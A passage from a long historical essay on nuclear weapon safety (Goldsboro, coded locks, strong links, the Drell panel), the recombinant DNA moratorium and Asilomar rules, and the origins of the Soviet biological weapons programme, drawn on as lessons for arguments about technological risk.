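Military planners knew early on that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was serious. Weaver describes a Defense Department study that assumed the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major earthquakes. It recommended that the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion be no more than one in 100,000 per year. A second study estimated that, with weapons loaded on aircraft, the chance was one in five per decade, or about 2 percent a year, roughly 2,000 times the recommended limit.

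### Goldsboro

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed, and two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each fell out. The bomber was on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled the arming pin from one of the bombs. The bomb then worked as if a crew had dropped it on purpose. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches responded to the fall, its timer ran and its parachute opened. When it hit the ground, it sent the signal to fire. One switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe" and blocked the signal.

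Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a 1969 memo that the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained and the Guardian published in 2013. Jones wrote that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that he also concluded this type of bomb was not safe enough for airborne alert.

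People still dispute how close the bomb came to detonating. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes an internal Sandia film that gives both readings. In one, the bomb "worked exactly like designed" because a safety switch was meant to prevent detonation and did. In the other, only one safeguard was left. According to the film, switches of this kind had operated unintentionally on about thirty other occasions. Such switches moved on receiving a 28-volt signal from the aircraft, and Weaver explains that loose wires in a crash could supply the same voltage. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told officials in 1963 that two wires had failed to cross by "the slightest margin of chance".

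Jones has the stronger case. Wellerstein points out that the sceptics' common reply, that an implosion bomb is very hard to set off by accident, is irrelevant when the bomb is running through its normal firing sequence. But nobody can estimate a probability from the near miss without knowing how many times such switches stayed on "safe" through crashes and short circuits.

Jones counted four safety mechanisms, of which three failed. Those three were meant to detect that the bomb had left the aircraft and was dropping, so the bomber's break-up and the bomb's fall defeated them all together. The weapon therefore had only one effective safeguard against a bomber breaking up in mid-air.

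The second bomb fell without a parachute. According to the official summary, there was no explosion, but according to a 1987 Sandia review, the bomb's high explosive detonated on impact. Part of the bomb, containing uranium, is still in the ground.

Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made the bombs respond better to this accident. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, writes that the kit was available but the Air Force had not yet installed it. Stevens spent three decades as an engineer in the nuclear weapons programme, and he sides with Sandia in most disputes. Still, he knew of no procedure, in 1961 or later, for promptly checking whether the weapons had a given safety fix.

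### Coded locks

Safety devices guard against accidents, while a *permissive action link*, or PAL, guards against unauthorized use. A PAL is a coded lock built into the weapon's hardware that keeps the weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authority.

By 1960, Sandia's engineers had developed, as a safety device, a switch that closed only on receiving a series of electrical pulses. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos saw it at a briefing. In December 1960 he toured Europe with members of Congress who were worried about who really controlled the American weapons stationed there with NATO forces, and he realised that the switch could address their concern by serving as a lock. On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in NATO support roles. The armed services had already insisted on changing the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action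 link, and Stevens recalls that some officers deeply resented the device.

Sandia kept the coded locks separate from the safety switches because, as Stevens explains, the two should operate at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, after the commitment to a target is irrevocable, while a coded lock should open as soon as practicable after the authorised order arrives, so that the force is ready. Using one switch for both jobs would mean compromising on one of them.

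A well-known but disputed story holds that the Air Force defeated its own locks. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, kept the Minuteman unlocking code at eight zeros until 1977. He said the launch checklist required crews to check that the dials showed only zeros. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable a Minuteman. Neither statement is proof, though Blair had worked with the system and the Air Force had the records, as well as an interest in denying the story.

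The Navy's submarine missiles had no lock that required a code from outside the submarine. The launch order came from outside, but the crew could carry it out without such a code. The congressional panel that reviewed weapons safety in 1990 was satisfied with the locks on Air Force weapons and suggested that the Navy's exception be reconsidered.

### Palomares, Thule and the 1968 criteria

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker near Palomares, on the Spanish coast. The high explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered radioactive material, and the Americans shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. The crash and fire destroyed all four bombs, and their explosives spread plutonium over the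 ice.

Neither accident produced a nuclear explosion. The two accidents are the best field evidence for one-point safety, because explosives went off in several complete weapons under conditions no designer had chosen. So few cases can't demonstrate odds of one in a million, but the results matched the theory.

The government cancelled airborne alert the day after Thule, which Arms Control Wonk (2013) notes was seven years after Goldsboro. This was a form of abstention, and it probably did more for safety over the next decade than any new device, because it removed the most dangerous circumstances without requiring changes to the bombs. Safety improved partly because the flights had become less useful. According to Stevens, the military had already cut them back after Palomares, supposedly because they were expensive and missiles had taken over the urgent targets.

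In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set numerical limits on accidental detonation. The chance that a fault in a weapon would cause one must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and handling;
- one in a million per accident, in conditions such as a crash or fire.

Walske wanted to remove an ambiguity. The older rule said "one in a million" without specifying whether it meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. If it meant per weapon, then a stockpile of about 10,000 weapons gave a national risk of

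10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100.

Stevens says that no official could accept a 1 percent chance of an accidental nuclear explosion. A limit of one in a billion per weapon would lower that chance to one in 100,000. Walske chose this stricter limit by working backwards from a national risk that a politician could defend.

Wolfgang presents the criteria as a response to Palomares and Thule. Stevens dates the discussions to 1967, before the Thule accident, which can at most have sped them up. Walske wrote in his covering letter that he understood the new standards would add nothing to the time or cost of developing weapons. This was badly wrong, because Sandia's engineers soon found that they could not show that existing weapons met the standards.

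### Strong links and weak links

In 1968 Sandia set up a new safety group, which began damaging components to see what they would do. To the engineers' surprise, circuit boards melted and made new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and impacts could force switches shut. Designers had relied on these parts to keep electricity away from the detonators, but nobody could predict how they would behave in a fire.

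By 1972 Sandia had a design that did not depend on predicting every accident. A metal barrier encloses the parts that can set off the weapon and keeps out stray electricity. Electricity can reach those parts only through two *strong links*, switches made to stay open in a crash or fire. One closes only when it receives a complicated pattern of signals that is extremely unlikely to occur by chance. The other closes only when the weapon's motion matches its proper flight.

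A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier, so the barrier also encloses a *weak link*, a part that the weapon needs in order to explode and that fails permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links do. The fire disables the bomb before it can open a path to the detonators. Wolfgang compares the weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to break long before the steel around it melts.

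Using two strong links also reduces the number of tests needed. By the rule of three, engineers need about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that a device fails less than once in a thousand times, but about 3 million to show that it fails less than once in a million. If two devices each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million times. At Goldsboro one event had defeated three safeguards at once, so the new design gave the two strong links different triggers to keep their failures independent. Weaver concedes that true independence gets harder to achieve as a system gets more complex.

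### The wait

The new system entered service in 1977 on one model of the B61 bomb, but the Air Force soon bypassed part of it. Some of these bombs stood on alert in Europe under old F-4 fighters, which could not send the special signal in flight. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send it at the last practicable moment, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead used a bypass switch on the bomb's case, so in peacetime the aircraft stood on alert with one of the two strong links bypassed. This account, unlike the story of the zeros, comes from an engineer who argued the matter at the time.

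Sandia's management did not always welcome bad news either. In the 1960s the Sandia engineer Tom Brumleve wrote a memo titled "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which compared the large staff working on reliability with the small one working on safety. Sandia recalled the memo and kept a single copy on file. Stevens thought the memo was unfair to Sandia, but admits that critics could call its recall suppression. Management did, however, call a review of nuclear safety in 1968 and set up the new group.

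In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, drew on the group's findings to warn the Atomic Energy Commission about the bombs and missiles on aircraft that stood ready for quick take-off. Until the weapons could be modified or replaced, he wanted to restrict such alerts to missions that national security absolutely required. Stevens describes the response as mostly delay, disguised as detailed studies of each weapon. Sandia also showed its burned circuit boards to visiting officials, about 5,000 of them by 1990. One early visitor, Don Cotter, reacted angrily. He was then a senior Defense Department official, and had earlier helped to develop the coded locks as a Sandia engineer.

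The military resisted because retrofits cost money that the services preferred to spend on new weapons, and because a bomber taken off alert might be destroyed on the ground in a surprise attack. But even people who accepted those reasons thought the delay was long. A presidential task group found in 1985 that engineers had identified technical improvements in 1973, and called it "distressing" that modifications began only in 1984.

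Another dispute concerned the explosive around the core. Engineers had developed a less sensitive kind, which enters the table below beside the conventional kind.

| | Conventional explosive | Insensitive explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Impact speed needed to detonate it | about 100 mph | 1,200–1,300 mph |
| Energy per pound | full | about two-thirds |
| Share of US stockpile using it, early 1990 | 75 percent | 25 percent |

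In 1983 officials chose the conventional explosive over the safer one for the warheads on the Navy's new Trident II missile. The safer explosive would have meant slightly weaker warheads, about 10 percent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Officials judged the safety gain too small to justify any of these, because submarines are isolated from the public.

The matter became public in the spring of 1990. Energy Department officials told the Senate that all the weapons were now safe, but testimony from the directors of the three weapons laboratories undercut that claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Warhead Safety Problems Cited* (1990). The House then appointed a panel of three physicists, chaired by Sidney Drell of Stanford.

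That December, the panel's report, *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), found that only 52 percent of the stockpile had the strong-link system, 18 years after its invention. The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on runway alert. People had been warning since 1974 that a fire on the aircraft might scatter the missile's plutonium or cause a nuclear explosion. The Defense Secretary took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the problem became public.

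New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that earlier calculations were inadequate and sometimes misleading, and that for some warheads the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was greater than anyone had believed. These problems were found 45 years after the first bomb, in a field that had excellent physicists and had conducted hundreds of test explosions. The panel wanted independent teams to try to find flaws in each design. It also wanted to reverse the burden of proof in disputes, so that someone had to show that a weapon was safe rather than that it was dangerous.

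### Skill and luck

No country is known to have had an accidental nuclear detonation. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a report to Congress, Ray Kidder, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, called the American nuclear safety record "perfect". The engineers deserve much of the credit. They foresaw the danger, one-point safety held in real crashes, and at Goldsboro the last switch prevented a nuclear detonation. Their record is more impressive because the hazard was real.

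The record of no accidental nuclear explosions is still weaker evidence than it looks. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents. By the rule of three, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion are compatible with a risk as high as about 9 percent per accident. Many of the 32 also involved bombs with no core inside, and these provide no evidence about sealed ones. In its full report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the Drell panel praised the military's care but warned against complacency, however "successful—and lucky" a system had been.

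Luck mattered most between the late 1950s, when sealed weapons arrived, and the slow spread of strong links after 1977. Bombers flew or stood on alert with weapons on board, and nobody understood how those weapons would behave in a fire. By 1972 the engineers had identified the problem and a fix, but they could not make the armed services install it while the competition with the Soviet Union lasted. Much of the eventual improvement came from getting rid of old weapons after the Cold War. By the mid-1990s even *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, from the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns for disarmament, judged the weapons in the planned American arsenal fully protected against accidental nuclear explosion.

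Other countries' weapons are harder to assess. McNamara told the same 1963 meeting that the Soviet Union was probably spending less than the United States on preventing accidental launches. Weaver describes studies from the mid-1990s that recommended informal exchanges on safety among the five recognised nuclear powers, and he would like to include India and Pakistan. A drawback, according to the studies, is that a rival with safer weapons might be able to keep them at higher readiness.

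## Recombinant DNA, 1973–1984: the moratorium and the Asilomar rules

Sandia's engineers had a fix for their weapons by 1972, but the armed services took many years to install it. In molecular biology, the people who worried about dangerous experiments with DNA were also the people who would be doing them, so they could stop on their own. They did so before anyone was known to have been hurt, then wrote safety rules and went back to work. The optimistic argument depends on this episode more than on any other, and it is the one Kurzweil cited.

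### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from simian virus 40 into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The virus infects monkeys and causes tumours in hamsters. *E. coli* was the standard organism of molecular biology, and it also lives in the human gut.

Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course taught by Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Pollack telephoned Berg and told him how dangerous he thought it was. Berg was annoyed, but after asking other colleagues he could not dismiss the worry. In 1972 his group joined the virus DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, but Berg decided not to put the result into living bacteria.

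Pollack later said that he would probably have explained away his concerns if the experiment had been his own. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for MIRI, found that Berg and two other leading figures had also noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's might not be.

Berg's method required many enzymes and much skill, so few laboratories could have copied it. In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described an easier method at a conference in New Hampshire. He used an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs and leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces cut by the same enzyme will stick together, even if one comes from a frog and the other from a bacterium. Berg later said that the new method could have been a high-school experiment.

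The audience discussed the hazards that evening. The next morning they voted overwhelmingly to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into them, and by a smaller majority to publish the request. They acted quickly, but nobody had prepared for the technique. David Baltimore, a virologist who later helped lead the safety effort, told Grace that it had taken him completely by surprise, and she found no sign that anyone had predicted it years ahead.

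### The 1974 letter

The Academy asked Berg to chair a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to postpone inserting DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The committee asked only for caution about joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The signers included Boyer, his collaborator Stanley Cohen of Stanford, and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA.

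Berg and Baltimore say that everyone observed the moratorium. Grace accepts this, and no violation has come to light, but nobody inspected laboratories, so the evidence is mostly the organisers' word. Their claim is still believable, because the committee kept its list of restricted experiments short, partly so that others would accept it, and asked for a pause of only months. A scientist who cheated would also have gained little, because the reward for an experiment comes from publishing it, which would have exposed the violation.

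Some of the signatories came to regret the letter. Watson soon turned against any regulation of the field. He recalled waiting a couple of years to do the experiments he wanted and spending that time thinking "about regulations, not about science."

### The conference

The Asilomar conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Its five organisers were Berg, Baltimore, Sydney Brenner, Richard Roblin and Maxine Singer. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers mainly invited people who were doing or planning recombinant DNA experiments, along with experts who could help judge the hazards.

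Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and the use of the new methods in weapons. Berg said this was because the participants had no control over germ warfare and a debate on medical ethics would have taken up the whole meeting. One of the working groups warned about military uses anyway and recommended a treaty to ban them.

That left the risk of an accident, about which people speculated a lot with very little data. In the months before the meeting, Ananda Chakrabarty had described his plan to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose, the tough fibre in plants, which he hoped would help feed people in poor countries. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama in Birmingham, replied that if such bacteria settled in human intestines and digested the fibre there, bowel disease and cancer might increase. Allan Campbell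 of Stanford worried about spreading the genes that let some bacteria take nitrogen from the air. He thought a catastrophe was extremely unlikely, but would be so large that a few thousand extra cancer deaths would seem minor in comparison.

Bernard Davis of Harvard thought most of this was misguided. He argued that gut bacteria must already be picking up foreign DNA all the time, and that any combination that helped them spread would have become common long ago. He concluded that a new laboratory hybrid would lose the competition with wild bacteria and endanger only the people handling it. Later discoveries supported his premise that DNA often moves between species in nature. But a gene can harm people without helping the bacterium that carries it, and one that spreads poorly can still infect a laboratory worker.

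Few participants were qualified to settle such questions. Boyer admitted they had arrived without knowing much about infectious disease. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained who might have to pay if an experiment injured somebody. Berg remembered that several scientists "blanched", and he thought this session did more than any other to persuade them that they had to recommend something before going home.

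The organisers wrote a draft at the end of the third day and planned to present it as their own statement, because they expected to lose a vote. Brenner asked for a vote anyway. One observer reported that no more than five or six hands went up against any point. Cohen voted against letting the organisers write up a "consensus" afterwards, and saw only Watson and Joshua Lederberg join him. He said that people with contrary opinions had been afraid to voice them, and Boyer called the week a nightmare. They may be right about the mood, but the organisers had expected to lose, so they can hardly have believed that they had frightened everyone into agreement.

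The committee then redrafted the text, and some participants were unhappy with the changes. The conference never discussed how to check that laboratories obeyed the rules, but the organisers put a possible scheme in an appendix.

### Matching containment to risk

The final statement rests on two principles. Containment should be part of the design of every experiment, and it should be as strong as the estimated risk requires. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of risk, each of which adds precautions to the one before:

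| Level | Main precautions | Typical experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inward, weakened bacteria | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria |
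| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more drugs |

The precautions at the lower levels show how casual laboratories had been. Many newcomers to the field were biochemists who had never handled germs, and Berg recalled that experienced microbiologists were appalled to see students pour gallons of bacterial culture down the drain.

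The statement also listed experiments that nobody should do yet, because no available containment was good enough. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying the genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. The participants had therefore kept a small part of the moratorium with no end date, though the rules could be changed.

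The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, turned the statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. It named the levels of physical containment P1 to P4, with P1 being an ordinary laboratory bench and P4 a sealed unit of the kind built for the deadliest germs. Anyone who wanted NIH money had to follow the guidelines, but private companies did not have to.

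The NIH also graded the bacteria. EK1 was the ordinary laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with carriers for the new DNA that did not readily move to other bacteria. EK2 was a strain that scientists had deliberately weakened and tested in the laboratory. EK3 was a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals or people. To some extent, a laboratory could use a safer strain to make up for less physical containment. For DNA from monkeys or humans, for example, it could use an EK2 strain in a P4 laboratory or an EK3 strain in a P3 laboratory.

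### A bacterium that could not live outside

The most original idea to come out of Asilomar was to build a limit into the organism by using a weakened strain. The conference statement called such biological barriers the most important means of stopping the new DNA from spreading.

To qualify as EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could keep the inserted DNA going under conditions that imitated the outside world. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so a spill of one millilitre would leave at most about

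1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10 survivors.

Ten litres would leave about 100,000. The limit on large cultures therefore made sense even for weakened bacteria.

A bacterial survival rate of one in 100 million was easy to test directly, unlike the similarly small odds that nuclear weapons designers struggled to prove. By the rule of three, testing about 300 million bacteria and finding no survivors would be enough, and a third of a millilitre of culture contains that many. It was harder to establish whether conditions in a dish were close enough to those in a human intestine or a sewer.

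Curtiss went home from Asilomar expecting to build such a strain within weeks, but it took him and his colleagues more than a year. Their main idea was to disable a gene that *E. coli* needs to make diaminopimelic acid, a component of its cell wall that human tissue does not supply. Without the acid, a growing bacterium should burst. But some of the bacteria survived by coating themselves in slime, so the team also removed the genes for the slime. Other bacteria could regain a lost ability through a single chance mutation, so the team deleted whole stretches of DNA, which a mutation can't restore. They also made the strain dependent on thymine, an ingredient of DNA, and sensitive to the bile in the gut.

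Curtiss named the result χ1776 (chi-1776) in honour of the American bicentennial. It grew slowly, and traces of detergent on badly rinsed glassware could kill it, which made it safe but unpleasant to work with. Grace reports, from an interview with the Harvard geneticist George Church, that the disabled bacteria survived better than people believed at the time. If the inserted DNA had been dangerous, the margin of safety would have been smaller than the official figure.

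### Under pressure

The rules soon hindered several groups that were racing to make bacteria produce human insulin. Diabetics then used insulin from pigs and cattle. The first step was to copy the insulin gene of a rat. In early 1977 a group at Boyer's university did this with a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. When the scientists realised their mistake, they destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with an approved carrier and published those results. A news story in Science made the violation public that September.

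The NIH certified the same carrier a few months later, so nobody was in danger. But the case contradicts the stronger claims about compliance, because a journalist made it public even though the university had a safety committee and the scientists knew there were rules.

Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard took the rules more seriously, which made its work harder. Copying the human gene required a P4 laboratory, so in September 1978 the team flew to Porton Down, the British government's former germ-warfare laboratory. After weeks of showers and changes of clothing, they found that rat DNA had contaminated their sample and that they had copied the rat gene again. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, had already beaten them by assembling the human gene chemically instead of taking it from human cells, and so avoided the strictest requirements. This was legal and probably quite safe, but it shows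 how quickly competitors will look for ways around a safeguard.

Outsiders intervened too. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists. The board heard months of testimony and in early 1977 let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. Members of Congress proposed national laws, and leading biologists lobbied against them. Singer wrote in 1976, "We are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", arguing that laws would be too inflexible. None of the bills passed. Berg told Grace that politicians lost interest in a ban when they saw the technology could make money.

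### Why the rules were relaxed

The Asilomar statement anticipated that the rules would start strict and be loosened as scientists learned more. The NIH's first major revision, at the end of 1978, exempted roughly a third of experiments and reduced the precautions for many others. By the early 1980s most work with *E. coli* K-12 was exempt or needed only P1 containment.

The best reason for this was evidence about K-12. The strain had lived in laboratories since the 1920s and had lost much of its ability to live anywhere else. British researchers had fed it to human volunteers in 1975, and it generally disappeared within days. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what it would take to make K-12 dangerous. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium needs many traits at once, such as the ability to cling to the gut wall, resist the body's defences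 and pass to a new host. The chairman reported unanimous agreement that inserting a piece of DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen.

Biologists also discovered in 1977 that most animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that don't code for protein. Animal cells edit these out when they read a gene, but bacteria can't. A random piece of animal DNA was therefore much less likely to make a working protein in *E. coli* than people had assumed at Asilomar.

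Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH ran the most direct test of Berg's original worry. Working in a P4 laboratory, they put the complete DNA of polyoma, a tumour virus of mice, into weakened *E. coli*. Polyoma was a good choice because it infects mice very easily and the infection is easy to detect. Mice fed or injected with the bacteria did not become infected. When the researchers extracted the hybrid DNA and injected it directly, some forms caused infection, though much less readily than the virus itself. Critics pointed out that this second result got less attention than the first.

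These findings turned one novel hazard largely into a known one, which is what a moratorium should allow time for, but they covered only one strain of one species. Susan Wright, a historian of science, argues in her book *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the official summaries of Falmouth made the agreement sound broader than it was. The participants had agreed about epidemics caused by K-12, but not that its DNA could never pass to hardier bacteria in the gut or that laboratory workers faced no danger. She thinks fear of falling behind companies and foreign rivals did at least as much as evidence to loosen the rules.

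The dates fit both her account and the scientists', since the first big revision came within months of human insulin and about eighteen months after Falmouth. Because the evidence and the money favored the same change, the episode can't show which would have prevailed if they had conflicted.

### What the success consisted of

Berg always regarded Asilomar as proof that scientists could govern themselves. The researchers had drawn attention to a danger in their own work before anyone else noticed it, accepted a delay and worked in front of journalists. He said this won them public trust they would never have had if outsiders had raised the alarm. He also thought they succeeded because they stuck to technical questions that experts could answer.

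His critics object to that. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, collect their arguments, including those of Ben Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, two scholars of science and democracy. The critics argue that the people who stood to benefit from the research decided which risks counted, and left out weapons, commerce and the engineering of human beings. Everyone else could only react to their decisions. On this view, self-regulation succeeded mainly in keeping regulators away. Blue and Hogan extend the criticism to the AI principles drawn up at another Asilomar meeting in 2017.

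The critics' objection to the agenda is well supported. The rules were designed for engineered organisms that stayed indoors, but within ten years scientists wanted to release some on purpose. In 1983 the NIH approved a plan to spray potato plants in California with bacteria altered to protect them from frost. In May 1984 a federal judge, John Sirica, stopped the test because the NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. Participants at a meeting 25 years after Asilomar, including many of the original organisers, concluded that scientists alone could no longer settle such matters. About 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary in February 2025, and the programme included biological weapons.

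A wider debate in 1975 might not have made anyone safer. The Cambridge board included ordinary citizens and reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. A conference of biologists also could not stop a government's weapons programme, as Berg said, though it could have warned more forcefully about one.

A third interpretation is that the rules were never really tested, because the danger they were meant to control hardly existed. This matters more for the argument about AI than the other two interpretations. Grace comes close to this view. She concludes that Asilomar probably did not avert the disasters it was aimed at, because these turned out to be close to non-existent, and that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known this. She does not fault the people who urged caution, because precautions against an unlikely catastrophe can be reasonable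 even if it never comes. If this interpretation is right, the earlier calculation gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the 39 clean years.

Grace also asks how the rules would have performed if the danger had been real. In her example, organisms escape about once a month, and good precautions halve the rate. If each escape causes a stomach ache, the precautions halve the harm, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by only about a month. The Asilomar rules would probably have reduced ordinary accidents, and they certainly taught careless biochemists better habits. Nobody knows whether they could have contained an organism that must never escape.

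### Has there really been no incident?

Defenders of the record often say that recombinant DNA has caused no documented harm to public health. Berg told Grace, more cautiously, that scientists had made a huge number of hybrids over several years and nothing with serious consequences had happened. This is well supported for epidemics, because laboratories all over the world have done such experiments for half a century and doctors would have noticed a new disease spreading from them.

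This claim is weaker when applied to laboratory workers. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy whom Grace quotes, wrote that laboratories had no programmes to monitor whether their organisms were infecting staff. An infection without symptoms would have gone unrecorded, and hardly anyone would have traced a cancer to an experiment twenty years earlier. In 1986 a cluster of cancers came to light among researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Later studies did not establish a cause, and these scientists had also worked with radioactive materials and toxic chemicals. The case shows how hard it would be to confirm or rule out such a harm, but it is not evidence that recombinant DNA caused cancer.

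In 1989 a painful blood and muscle disease struck more than 1,500 Americans and killed at least 37. Investigators traced it to L-tryptophan, a food supplement, from a single Japanese manufacturer, Showa Denko. The company had recently switched to a new genetically engineered strain of bacteria to make it and, at about the same time, had cut back on a purification step. Most experts blame impurities in the product, but because the two changes overlapped, nobody has established how much the new strain contributed. The Asilomar rules would not have prevented the outbreak, since nothing escaped from a laboratory. But anyone who says that genetic engineering has caused no incidents at all needs a reason to exclude this one.

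### Why restraint was possible

Scientists in other fields have tried to repeat Asilomar, but the original owed much to its circumstances. The field was small, and most of the people who could do the experiments knew one another. Nearly all the biologists depended on public money, so once the NIH adopted the guidelines, a laboratory that ignored them risked its grants. The full pause lasted only seven months and covered a short list of experiments, while the rest of molecular biology carried on. Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspects a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today, partly because competition is more intense.

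There was also very little money at stake in 1974. Genentech was not founded until 1976, and no company was losing customers to a rival while the scientists deliberated. Companies later generally followed the guidelines voluntarily. Grace attributes this to social pressure and strong incentives to comply, and companies had more money than universities to spend on safety. But by then the rules were being loosened every few years, so they became easier to follow.

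The scientists might have achieved less if conscience had been their only motive. They were also afraid of lawsuits and of Congress, and strict rules of their own were the best protection against both.

Even under these conditions, the agreement did not bind the Soviet government. Britain and other Western countries adopted similar rules, but the Soviet Union was secretly starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons when its biologists attended Asilomar.

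## Secret weapons work and laboratory escapes, 1972–2021

The Soviet government had signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but its secret weapons work from around the time of the Asilomar conference grew into the largest biological weapons programme in history.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed President Nixon's announcement in November 1969 that the United States would give up its germ weapons. Britain drafted a ban that covered research and provided for inspections. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions before the signing in April 1972. The convention therefore banned a whole class of weapons but included no way to check that governments complied.

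Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, and the microbiologist Raymond Zilinskas wrote the standard history of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of the official records are still secret, so they relied on interviews with former weapons scientists and some leaked Politburo papers. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention.

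### A scientist's proposal

In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016), Zilinskas holds two men mainly responsible for the expansion. One was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a protein chemist who became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in his mid-thirties and was one of only two scientific advisers to the Politburo. He knew Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov concluded that the fastest way to get money for the new genetics was to promote its military uses.

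According to Vladimir Pasechnik, a weapons scientist who later defected, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that national defence required biological weapons based on modern biotechnology. Pasechnik had heard about the memorandum from friends but never read it. Ovchinnikov reportedly also said that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas admits the remark may be apocryphal, but nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the programme's most influential advocate. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted the power and the research money.

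The other man was Yefim Smirnov, the general who had run the biological programme since 1954. Some of his colleagues thought germ weapons were pointless for a country with so many nuclear weapons, and the new genetics gave him a counterargument.

This episode counts against relying on scientists' restraint. Szilárd and Franck had tried, with little success, to hold their governments back, but Ovchinnikov proposed a weapon to his, largely to get funding for research.

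Soviet fear of the United States helped him. Soviet officials did not trust Nixon's announcement, and the KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still at work in secret. The FBI and the Army had encouraged this belief after November 1969 by using a double agent to tell Moscow that an American programme continued. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 book, reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced Soviet suspicions. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials that it did not affect the decision. Zilinskas is sure that the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the American programme had ended, though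 they may not have told anyone else.

The United States gave up biological weapons first, and many Soviet officials took this as a trick. Sakharov thought Stalin would have reacted the same way if the United States had given up the hydrogen bomb, which it did not do.

### Biopreparat

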